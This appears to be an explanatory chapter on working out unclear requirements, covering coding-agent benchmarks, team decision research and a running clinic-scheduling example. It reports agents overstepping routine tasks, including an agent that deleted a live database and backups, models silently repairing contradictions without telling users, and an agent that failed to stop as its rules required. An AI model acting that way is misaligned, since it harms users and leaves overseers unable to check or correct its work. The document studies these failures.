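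In a larger project, an agent has to find out what the user wants and then act on it over hours of work. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICAE-Bench* with 480 open-source programs, 40 in each of 12 programming languages. They described each program in detail, using an average of 6,764 tokens (words or parts of words), and then reduced the description to a vague request averaging 276 tokens.

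The agent must build the whole program from a request that leaves out slightly more than 20 points on average. It can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The user gives only prepared answers and covers at most three points at a time, so 16 good questions would be plenty. Peng and colleagues then run the finished program on test inputs and compare its output with the original program's, so the agent can organize the code as it likes.

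| Model | Hidden requirements recovered | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 27.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 21.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.3% | 0.8% |

These models are no longer the newest, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can build today. The gap between the two columns is more informative. GPT-5.5 found out more than Opus 4.8 but passed slightly fewer tests. No model got more than 13 of the 480 programs entirely right.

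Some of these failures occur because building a program from nothing is hard. To separate this from the difficulty of asking questions, Peng and colleagues took 50 of the smaller projects and gave the agents the vague request along with every answer they could have obtained. Four of the six models still did worse than with the complete description. In Laban and Hayashi's short tasks, a list of pieces had worked almost as well as the original text. But when 20 or more points have to fit into one program, having them already organized seems to help.

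Allowing more questions raised the pass rate only up to a point. On the smaller projects, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests when it could ask 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. It also recovered more requirements with 24 questions than with 8. Results also depended on the software used to run the model. When GPT-5.5 ran in OpenHands instead of Claude Code, it recovered slightly more requirements, but its pass rate fell from 53.3% to 31.5%.

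The benchmark measures only recovery, because the original program determines every right answer. An agent might discover halfway through that a different program would serve the user better, just as the clinic's draft revealed a better report, but it would lose points for building that program.

The largest improvement came from giving the agent examples it could use to check its work. The prepared answers include sample inputs with their correct outputs, which an agent can normally get only by asking. When Peng and colleagues put the same examples into the project as files that the agent could run, GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it recovered slightly fewer requirements by asking. It also did better on tests not among the examples. They tried this with only one model, but a plausible explanation is that the agent can tell from a failed example which part of its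 draft to change. The clinic's analyst could do the same by saving the call at 5 p.m. and the emergency slot as test cases and running them again after every revision of the report.

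## Agreeing on the problem in a team

The analyst now has to find out why 36 afternoon slots stayed unbooked, and nobody at the clinic knows the whole answer. The receptionist opens the slots, the doctors decide when they work, and the manager sees only the monthly totals. So the analyst asks the manager, the receptionist and one of the doctors to meet. Until now, the manager could settle any question about the report, but these three may not agree on what the question is.

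### A shared picture of the problem

Roschelle and Teasley (1995), in *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving*, used a case study of people learning together at a computer to describe the "joint problem space" that such a group has to build. This is a shared understanding of the goal, the relevant features of the situation, the available actions, and the methods for solving the problem. Partners build it by negotiating meanings, so it depends on the same grounding that two people do when they check what a word like "late" means.

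Suppose the doctor says that the clinic should open afternoon slots a week ahead. The receptionist answers that they can't, because the doctors' rota arrives only the day before. "Then the rota has to come out on Mondays," says the manager. The doctor proposes an action, the receptionist points out an obstacle, and the manager proposes a way to remove it. None of them came to the meeting with this plan, so they have worked out a small part of the specification together. They may still lack a shared goal, since the manager wants fewer idle hours and the receptionist wants fewer telephone calls.

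A group can also fail after one of its members proposes the right idea. Barron (2003) studied sixth-graders who solved problems face to face in groups of three, without a tutor. According to Schmid's summary in *When smart groups fail* (2026), neither the students' earlier achievement nor the number of correct ideas in a group explained which groups succeeded. How the students responded to each other did matter. Successful groups discussed or accepted correct proposals, while less successful groups ignored or rejected them. Proposals in the less successful groups were also less related to what the others had just been discussing. Students from the successful groups still did better when they later solved similar problems alone.

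Barron concluded that partners have to manage both the content of the problem and their relationship with each other. At the clinic, the receptionist might mention the late rota while the manager and the doctor are arguing about text reminders. If neither replies, the group gains nothing from the idea, even though it is right. Barron observed how responsive group members were to each other but did not vary this experimentally, so some other quality of the successful groups could have produced both the better listening and the better answers.

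### Specialists who see different problems

Everyone at the meeting might agree that "the afternoons are a problem" but have different problems in mind. The doctor thinks of patients who wait too long for care, the receptionist thinks of the hour spent each day finding replacements, and the manager thinks of salaries paid for idle time. Booking two patients into every slot would solve the manager's problem but make the receptionist's worse.

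Cronin and Weingart (2007), in *Representational gaps, information processing, and conflict in functionally diverse teams*, call such differences representational gaps. People from different specialties are more likely to see the team's task differently, and so to disagree about what the team needs to succeed. Cronin and Weingart argue that this creates conflict because teammates are trying to solve "essentially incompatible problems." More facts won't necessarily help, because the manager and the receptionist can accept the same table of empty slots and still want different things done about it.

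*Conflict across representational gaps* (2019), by the same researchers, traces these gaps to assumptions that one person makes and the listener does not. They think the resulting conflict could help people learn if someone managed it well, but that informative debate more often turns into divisive argument. strategy+business' *Conflict May Enhance Team Performance* summarizes a survey of 21 student teams from design, engineering and business, which suggests that conflict can improve performance and creativity, but *Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity* finds that representational gaps make teams worse at combining what they know. The survey is too small to settle the matter, and both findings could hold if disagreement helps only when people notice what they disagree about.

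### Facts that only one person has

Even a team that agrees on the question can miss the answer if its members hold different facts. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which people can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds privately.

Suppose the three people at the clinic are weighing two explanations for the unbooked slots. Either patients don't want afternoon appointments, or the clinic opens the slots too late for anyone to book them.

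| Fact | Supports | Manager | Receptionist | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers usually ask for a morning | Unwanted | knows | knows | knows |
| Few buses run after 3 p.m. | Unwanted | knows | knows | knows |
| Mornings fill up first | Unwanted | knows | knows | knows |
| The waiting list is growing | Too late | knows | knows | knows |
| The booking log shows that most of the 36 slots opened the day before | Too late | knows | | |
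| Afternoon slots opened a week ahead fill within a day | Too late | | knows | |
| Several patients wanted an afternoon and found none to book | Too late | | | knows |

If all the facts count equally, each person has three for "unwanted" and two for "too late," so they would vote unanimously for "unwanted." Yet together they have four facts for "too late" and only three for "unwanted." If only the manager shares a private fact, the other two have three facts on each side, and the manager still favors "unwanted." Everyone favors "too late" only once all three have shared their private facts.

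The three team members are unlikely to mention all three private facts by chance. Suppose each person mentions any fact they know with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Then at least one of them mentions a given shared fact with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A given private fact comes up with probability 50%, and all three come up in only 12.5% of meetings (0.5³).

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) proposed this explanation and added a second bias, people's tendency to mention facts that support what they already prefer. They tested it on students who met in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points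 but all four of A's bad ones, though the four members together still had all the information.

When everyone had all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with only 18% of 38 groups when the facts were divided among members. Discussion tended to strengthen the first impression. In groups where the researchers had tilted the descriptions toward B, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% after it. This happened even though the students had heard beforehand that their partners might have different information. All seven groups that found A despite the divided facts included at least two members who had favored A from the start.

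A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, which cites it, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them. Larger groups also spent a greater share of their discussion on what everyone already knew.

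*‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports the meta-analysis's effect sizes for two ways of handling private facts. Information coverage, the extent to which a group mentions its private facts at all, correlated with decision quality at *r* = 0.56. Discussion focus, the extent to which the group concentrates on those facts, correlated at only 0.25. Squaring these correlations shows that coverage accounts for about 31% of the variation in decision quality and focus for about 6%. At the clinic, mentioning the booking log once would therefore seem to matter more than discussing it at length.

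Sharing all the information doesn't guarantee a good decision, because people judge new facts by how well they fit the option they already prefer. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would still fail even if they shared every fact. In an experiment they describe, 40% of the groups that had to exchange facts first found the best option, compared with 7% of those that had to exchange preferences first. So the analyst should not open the meeting by asking who thinks patients dislike afternoons.

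Early disagreement also seems to help. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision and found that groups whose members preferred different candidates did better than those who all favored the same inferior candidate. Stasser and Titus had expected this but did not find it in their smaller experiment. Staged disagreement works less consistently. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues review, assigning each member a candidate to defend brought out more private facts but did not improve the decision. In another, appointing a devil's advocate improved decisions but caused more personal friction.

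### Symptoms and causes before solutions

Teams that face a vague complaint such as "the afternoons are a problem" first have to decide what the problem is, whereas groups given a hidden profile only have to find the best answer on a list of options. In *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation*, Baer, Dirks and Nickerson (2012) predict a set of obstacles that make teams of people with different backgrounds frame their problem too narrowly. They argue that a good procedure should overcome each obstacle, and give the example of collaborative structured inquiry, in which the team agrees on the symptoms, then on the causes, and only then discusses solutions.

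At the clinic it might go as follows.

| Step | What the team does | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Lists what people have noticed: idle doctors, a growing waiting list, an hour a day of telephone calls | "Patients forget," which is a cause |
| Causes | Asks what could produce each symptom, such as a late rota or too few buses | "Send reminders," which is a solution |
| Solutions | Proposes changes and checks each against the agreed causes | Nothing |

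The first step puts the receptionist's telephone calls on the list before the manager defines the problem as idle doctors. Proposing a solution early would also reveal what its supporter prefers, and the others would then judge new facts by whether they fit that solution.

There is little direct evidence that the procedure works. Baer and colleagues derived it from theory, and an earlier draft, *A Theory of Strategic Problem Formulation*, discusses its use in several real organizations. These cases show that teams can follow the steps, but not that the steps improve how teams frame the problem. The indirect evidence is better. The experiment on exchanging facts before preferences tested a similar idea and found a large difference, though on a task with a known answer.

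The order of the steps also conflicts with Rittel and Webber's argument that people can't state a wicked problem separately from its solutions. The designers in Dorst and Cross's study, too, learned what their problem was partly by trying to solve it. A reasonable compromise is to go through the steps once, draft a solution, and then return to the list of symptoms. Nicholson and colleagues tested a way to prompt such a second look by having groups imagine, after making a decision, that it had failed badly and explain why. In a hiring task, this improved both the exchange of facts and the decision.

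### Agents that review a design proposal

Developers of large open-source software projects agree on problems in public. Before anyone writes code for a major change, a contributor publishes a proposal, and experienced developers criticize it until they can accept a revised version. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) turns 58 of these discussions into a benchmark. The benchmark was first called SpecBench, but it is separate from Wang and colleagues' test of the same name.

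One proposal concerned Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over many computers. Suppose two jobs each need four graphics processors at the same time, and the system has only four. If each job gets two, both wait forever. The proposal was meant to prevent this, but it assigned processors one at a time and held them until a job had enough, so the same deadlock could occur. It also didn't specify whether one part of a program could start if another part could not. Finally, it let each program decide how long to hold its processors, which administrators should control in Kubernetes. Someone who read only the proposal could find the second flaw, but would need to know how the project's developers think to find the third.

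An agent receives the original proposal, the program's code and earlier proposals. It works alone and offline, and must list the flaws and suggest revisions. The researchers compare its list with 1,726 points taken from the human reviewers' comments. The agent gains credit for each point it matches and loses credit for contradicting one, with more weight on important points. A perfect score is 1.

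Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of the 23 agents, 0.447, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.420. Of the points, 35.6% were not found by any agent. Omissions made up 58% of the flaws reviewers raised, and agents found them least often, 22.8% of the time on average. Agents did worst of all on questions of scope and the reasons for major design decisions, where they matched 11.1% of the points.

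The result for omissions seems to contradict Pu and colleagues' suggestion that agents notice missing text more easily than vague text. Differences between the documents may explain this. An agent soon gets stuck if a one-line request leaves out a file name. But a long design proposal seems complete even when it leaves out something important, and the agent never has to carry it out.

Agents were also better at finding flaws than at agreeing with the team on how to fix them. When they had identified a flaw correctly, they matched only 47% of the revisions the reviewers had agreed on. The scoring gave no credit for ideas that no reviewer had raised, so some of the agents' other suggestions may have been good. The reviewers developed their specification by arguing about it, while the agents are scored on how much of the result they can recover.

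Hamblin and colleagues say the scores show a large gap between agents and human experts. But each discussion involved an average of 15 reviewers and 94 comments, so the scores compare one agent with a whole team. One reviewer working alone might not reach 0.447 either. The test also leaves out a reviewer's main job in a team, which is to raise doubts with the proposal's writer and respond to the answers.

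### Models pooling facts with each other

Developers increasingly have several models work on a problem together, in the hope that a group will know more than one model would. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. In one, four agents have to choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that a bridge leads there. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and a different agent is the only one who knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

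On average, 15 models from 2025 or earlier chose correctly 80.7% of the time when a single agent had all the facts, but only 30.1% when a group had to pool them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

The researchers also gave three of the tasks to groups of people. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
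|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. People therefore worked better as a group, even though GPT-4.1 used the facts better once it had them. This comparison is based on only three tasks.

To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. In one version, an extra agent summarized each round. In another, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the current favorite might be wrong. After two such rounds, the agents summarized the evidence and voted. In a third, every agent's first message automatically included everything it knew.

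| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Facts and objections first, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Everything disclosed at once | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine facts well but did not share them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised the success rate only to 46.7% on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. Larger groups benefited less from discussion, which raised success by about 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the two group sizes were tested on different tasks.

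Automatic disclosure works here because each agent has a short list of facts, nearly all of them relevant. But the receptionist knows thousands of things about the clinic and can't tell which ones the others lack. Requiring everyone to share a few facts and raise an objection is closer to what a real team could do, and it resembles the advice to exchange facts before preferences. Later models may pool facts better without such rules, but *Consilience* (2026) still describes existing methods for groups of models as only partial solutions when facts are divided among them.

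### Models that run a discussion among people

A model with no facts of its own can also help people pool what they know. Two large experiments have tested this and found different results.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five people to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, some had a sixth person as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o in that role. The model wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it, to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. The groups with GPT-4o shared more information, mainly because the quietest members participated more. But neither the model nor the human facilitators significantly affected the decision.

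Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose between candidates for a faculty job. In 92 of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and rated from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It intervened only if one of these scored above 70. It wrote to everyone together in half of these groups and to each person privately in the other half. Of the 46 groups without GPT-5, 15 (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of the two GPT-5 conditions.

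The second experiment may have succeeded because its model was newer and had better timing, but the tasks also differed. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong city. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the groups began with the kind of disagreement that had helped in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment. A facilitator may find it easier to keep an argument going than to start one among people who agree.

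Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore come from winning over a last dissenter. On average, fewer than half of the six private facts about the best candidate came up in any condition: 1.7 without a model, 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 with public ones. Only the increase with public messages was significant, yet private messages improved the decisions just as much.

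Both experiments gave people a fixed list of options, and the researchers had decided beforehand which was best, so they are weak evidence about whether a model can help a team that still disagrees about what its problem is. A model might do well at collecting symptoms separately from the manager, the receptionist and the doctor, before they hear each other's views. But it would then have to combine their answers into one list, and if it put the receptionist's telephone calls under "idle doctors", that grouping would determine whose problem the team solves. The three of them should check the list against what each originally wrote before they move on to causes.

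## Assumptions that are never stated

The analyst now checks the 36 unbooked slots against the rota and finds that 8 of them belonged to a doctor who was on leave. The booking system had created those slots anyway. Nobody at the meeting had mentioned leave, so the analyst has to decide whether to count the 8 slots. Suppose the manager would want to exclude them, since no doctor was idle.

| What the analyst does | What the report contains | What follows |
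|---|---|---|
| Guesses wrong, silently | "36 unbooked slots" | The manager blames the late rota for 8 slots that nobody could have filled |
| Guesses right, silently | "28 unbooked slots" | The figure is right, but the manager can't tell how the analyst reached it |
| States the assumption | "28 unbooked slots, leaving out 8 when the doctor was on leave" | The manager can accept the rule or change it |

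In the first two rows, the analyst makes a silent assumption by filling a gap without telling the person who left it. The right guess does no harm this month, but it is still a fault because the manager can't check a choice they don't know about. The guess can also become wrong later. If the clinic hires a substitute the next time a doctor is on leave, patients can be booked into those slots, and a report that still excludes them will hide idle time.

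Readers don't want a report that lists every choice, so they need a test for which ones matter. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) offers one for programs that language models write. A choice is an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the program behaves as if it were true, and another choice would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently. The leave rule passes this test, but the column names in the analyst's working file do not.

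Even short programs contain several such choices. When GPT-4o was asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, it wrote seven lines of code that contained four. For instance, the program returned the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, and an empty list if no pair existed. Across 180 programming tasks, Wu's benchmark records 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. If a model makes four independent choices and gets each right 90% of the time, all four are right in only 66% of programs (0.9⁴). Someone who sees only the finished programs can't tell which ones contain a wrong choice.

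### Right answers that nobody discussed

Most tests score only the result, so they count a correct but unstated guess as a success. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores such guesses separately. Its 1,142 requests come from fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature vary over space and time. The researchers edited complete tasks by hand, removing necessary information from 570 and adding a contradiction to the other 572.

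The model under test has at most 11 turns and can ask one question in each. A simulated user answers from the complete task, or tells the model to make a reasonable assumption if the task doesn't contain the answer. The model then writes a final specification. Because the model is instructed to look for missing details and contradictions, the results don't show what it would do without that instruction.

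Another model answers three yes-or-no questions about each case. Does the specification correctly settle every problem the researchers planted (R)? Does it preserve what the user wanted (I)? Did the model being tested raise every planted problem with the user (G)? These answers are used to calculate three rates.

| Rate | Cases that count |
|---|---|
| Final resolution | R and I are both yes |
| Conversation-grounded resolution | R, I and G are all yes |
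| Silent resolution | R and I are yes, but G is no |

In one request, the user asked for "steady" heat conduction through a slab, with no time dependence, but supplied the equation ∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x², which describes how the temperature changes over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the slab's length and the temperature at each end. The user told it to make a reasonable assumption each time, so it chose 1 meter, 100°C and 25°C. It also replaced the equation with the steady version, ∂²T/∂x² = 0, without mentioning the contradiction.

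The specification is coherent and fits the word "steady," so the case counts toward final resolution and silent resolution, but not grounded resolution. If the model had asked whether the user wanted the steady temperatures or their change over time, and then written the same specification, the case would have counted as grounded. If it had kept the contradiction, the case would have counted toward none of the three. The difference between silent and grounded resolution matters to a user who copied the right equation but wrote "steady" by mistake. They would get a straight line from 100°C to 25°C, which doesn't show how fast the slab heats up. The length and the temperatures are less of a problem because the user knew the model was choosing them.

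GPT-5.2 had the highest grounded rate when information was missing (52.7%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest on contradictions (82.7%). These appear to be averages over the four fields, although the paper's abstract gives the 52.7% for fluid mechanics. The best model reached only 29.8% in fluid mechanics, compared with 72.1% for differential equations. The models settled few of the missing details about numerical methods, such as which solver to use. They rarely ran out of turns, since the median conversation took two to four.

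Final resolution exceeded grounded resolution by an average of 8.2 percentage points when information was missing and 14.7 points when it was contradictory. (Averaging the silent rates in the paper's detailed tables gives slightly lower figures, 7.2 and 13.2.) The gap may be larger for contradictions because the request already contains both options, so a model can pick the right one without learning anything from the user. The gap understates how often the models made silent assumptions, because silent wrong guesses are counted only as failures.

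The next table shows the results for contradictory requests about differential equations. The last column is the silent rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

| Model | Grounded | Silent | Silent share of right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 5.5% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2% | 17.8% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.0% | 6.8% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 26.0% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 31.5% | 100% |

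Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 31.5% of these contradictions and never raised one with the user. It seems to have asked no questions in this group, although its grounded rate on contradictions was 47 to 59% in the other three fields. Its behavior here is therefore a striking example of silent repair, but does not show how the model generally behaves.

Other features of the test make the silent rates uncertain. Models had instructions to choose the physically correct option if the user said to make assumptions, which may have encouraged Gemini to repair the heat equation itself. A model that labeled a choice as an assumption in its final specification would apparently still count as silent, because the score depends on the conversation. One expert who rated 80 cases agreed with the judging model only 71% of the time on whether the conversation had covered the problems.

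The researchers also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plainer prompt that told it only to ask the questions it naturally would. Compared with that prompt, the fuller instructions, which told it to look for contradictions, raised its grounded rate on contradictions by 18 points in fluid mechanics and 11 in materials science. When information was missing, they helped only in fluid mechanics. So users who don't ask a model to look for contradictions will probably see more silent repairs than these results show.

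### Agents that act on a guess

A user can read a specification before anyone acts on it, but a coding agent with access to live systems may act on its guess immediately. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report about an agent that was working on a test copy of a company's system but deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

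Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, measures how often agents overstep in this kind of work. It has 69 families of routine tasks, such as deleting an outdated branch of a program or undoing a faulty release. The requests are harmless, and each family has one right action. The researchers worded each request in 32 ways, which vary in how clearly they state the action and identify its object, and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without asking for permission.

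An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. The table shows percentages of all runs. In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped without asking a clear question.

| Agent and model | Right action only | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
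| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

When an agent acted, it overstepped 55.8 to 67.8% of the time. The paper's abstract gives this range for all runs. DeepSeek-v4 got the most tasks right and also overstepped most often, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

Vague references to objects caused most of the problems. When the request named a unique object, 67.9% of the agents' actions were right. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one," only 8.6% were right. The agents still acted in 59.5% of the runs with vague references, compared with 70.9% when the object was clear.

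The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). By the clinic's rule for asking, *p* × *L* > *c*, a larger loss *L* should lead to more questions even when the agent is just as sure of its guess. Li and colleagues' browser agents did ask more before acting, though often because users had invited the questions.

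Ji and colleagues used small or older models and conveyed the possible damage only through the wording of the requests. The agents also lacked the permission prompts that many companies keep on. The results are a reason to keep such prompts for live systems, but they don't predict how often a supervised agent would cause damage.

Stating limits can help. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. When the prompt listed what the agent was and wasn't allowed to do, the agent never went beyond the request. Without the list, it did so in 17.1% of runs. But a user can only write down limits that occur to them, so the agent also needs to reveal the choices it made.

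### Listing assumptions with the result

The simplest remedy is to attach a list of assumptions to each result. The list helps only if it is reasonably complete and someone reads it.

Language models can write such lists, but they leave things out. In Wu's method, a model reports its assumptions along with its code and links each one to the lines it affects, so that changing an assumption changes only those lines. The best open-source setup scored an F1 of 0.66 at identifying the decisions on the reference list. If omissions and unmatched entries were equally common, it would miss about a third of the listed decisions, and about a third of its own entries would match none of them. *Solver Agent* (2026), which describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics, explains why omissions are hard to avoid. The system must record how it interprets a problem before it starts, but it may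 make a choice without identifying it as one.

Users seem to care about these choices. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, watched 15 people analyze data with ChatGPT. Of their 301 prompts, 36 corrected something the model had assumed. The researchers then built two tools that displayed the model's assumptions and let people edit them. In a test, 18 people felt more in control with these tools than with an ordinary chat tool and found it easier to check and correct the work, but they didn't complete more tasks correctly or finish sooner. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't show that displaying assumptions helped anyone catch more errors.

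The clinic calculation shows how much depends on the reader. When the analyst guessed which afternoon session the manager meant, the guess was wrong with probability 0.4. A silent mistake cost 240 minutes, and one that the manager corrected after an hour cost 60. If the manager notices a wrong assumption with probability *r*, stating it has an expected cost of

0.4 × (60*r* + 240(1 − *r*)) minutes

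If *r* is 1, the time lost is 24 minutes. If *r* is 0.2, it is 82 minutes, not much less than the 96 minutes lost by saying nothing.

### Approving a plan before work starts

Many coding agents can write a plan and wait for approval, which lets the user correct an assumption before the agent acts on it. However, people often approve plans without much thought. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners. Six skimmed or rushed their reviews, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes."

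Usage figures are consistent with this. Felder and colleagues cite a system whose users approved 82% of plans, and Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, since most of the plans and requests may have been fine. Testing whether people notice bad plans requires an experiment that includes some.

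He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, ran a study with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent's plans were good for three tasks and flawed for the other three. When the plan was good, 75 to 97% of people had trust that matched its quality, depending on the task and the group. When the plan was flawed, only 3 to 27% did, so most people trusted flawed plans.

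Letting people edit the plans helped a little with the worst plan, which combined two actions in one step and led the agent to skip a transaction. 10 to 13% of people got the right result with editing, and nobody did without it. But editing lowered the average quality of the good plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 out of 5. The participants were online workers doing invented tasks, and they might have been more careful with their own money. The plans didn't indicate which steps rested on assumptions.

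Felder and colleagues' own system labels each assumption according to whether the agent found evidence for it in the code, took it from an outside source, intends to test it, or merely asserts it. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in this system and one in their agent's ordinary plan mode. With the labels, they felt more in control, spent longer, and commented more on what the software should do and how to test it. This suggests that marking assumptions leads to more useful reviews, but the researchers didn't plant any errors, so they couldn't measure how many the developers would catch.

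### Keeping a written specification with the code

Some developers have the agent write a full specification, which they approve and store with the program. Later readers, including other agents, can then see what the program is supposed to do. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 public software projects for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. Some practitioners found that reading the agent's draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided, so the draft helped them work out the specification as well as record it.

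But most people who used such tools without having built one read specifications only partly or had other agents review them. In the public projects, 98.3% of the specification files had a single recorded author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. People may have read or discussed the files elsewhere, but the records contain little evidence of it.

Specifications can also fail to match the program. One might give a user's session a 30-minute limit when the agent has implemented 60, or someone might later change the limit to 60 without updating the document. The practitioners reported both kinds of mismatch. In the projects, 81.5% of the specification files had only one recorded revision. That figure overstates how many were neglected, because it misses edits made before a file moved and many files were records of finished changes.

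Abdo and Brom's workflow adds more checks. A person approves every stage, a second agent looks for defects in each document, and a third may change only the files on a list. The researchers examined nine pieces of work from seven of their own projects. Five of the nine produced books or research documents instead of software. In the four sets of records that included review reports, the reviewing agent found a serious defect in 15 of 20 documents on first reading. Without that review, the person would often have been given a faulty document to approve. The main agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. The rules required it to stop each time, but it stopped only four times. Many of the changes came from the researchers' own requests, and the study had no comparison group. Still, it shows that an agent may not enforce a rule that exists only as an instruction.

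There is little evidence on whether such documents improve the finished work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls this the most pressing open question about the plan files it examined. Agarwal and colleagues suggest concentrating on the conditions a result must meet, because most practitioners who set or checked those conditions themselves didn't describe verification as a problem. For the clinic, that would mean a short list of cases with the right answer for each: the call at 5 p.m., the emergency slot, and now the doctor on leave. The manager could check the list in a minute, and the analyst could test every new version of the report against it.

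## Training models to ask and revise

If the analyst leaves out the absent doctor's 8 slots without asking, and the manager would have wanted them left out, the manager is as pleased with the report as if the analyst had asked. Language models often learn under similar conditions, which may be one reason they guess so readily.

### Why a model might learn not to ask

Most chatbots are trained partly on people's preferences. Raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. A reward model learns from these rankings to score new replies, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score well. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this discourages questions because raters judge each reply before the user responds, so they never see the answer that makes a question useful.

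Suppose raters compare two replies to the request for a report on "the afternoon session." One is a finished report on general appointments, which satisfies the 60% of managers who meant that session. The other asks, "Which session do you mean?" At this point the report scores 0.6 and the question scores 0 because it hasn't satisfied anyone yet, but the question would score 1 after one more exchange.

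Trinh and colleagues point out that benchmarks can have the same effect when they score only the result, because a lucky guess earns full credit. If a test has nobody to answer questions, asking one can only lower the model's score.

Zhang and colleagues offer their explanation as speculation, and the evidence for it is mixed. Shaikh and colleagues' training data supports it, since the replies marked as better contained fewer questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that also fits. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. Another first asks about the user's preferences. A model that rated each reply for helpfulness gave the code a higher score, but a score based on how the conversation would continue was much higher for the questions.

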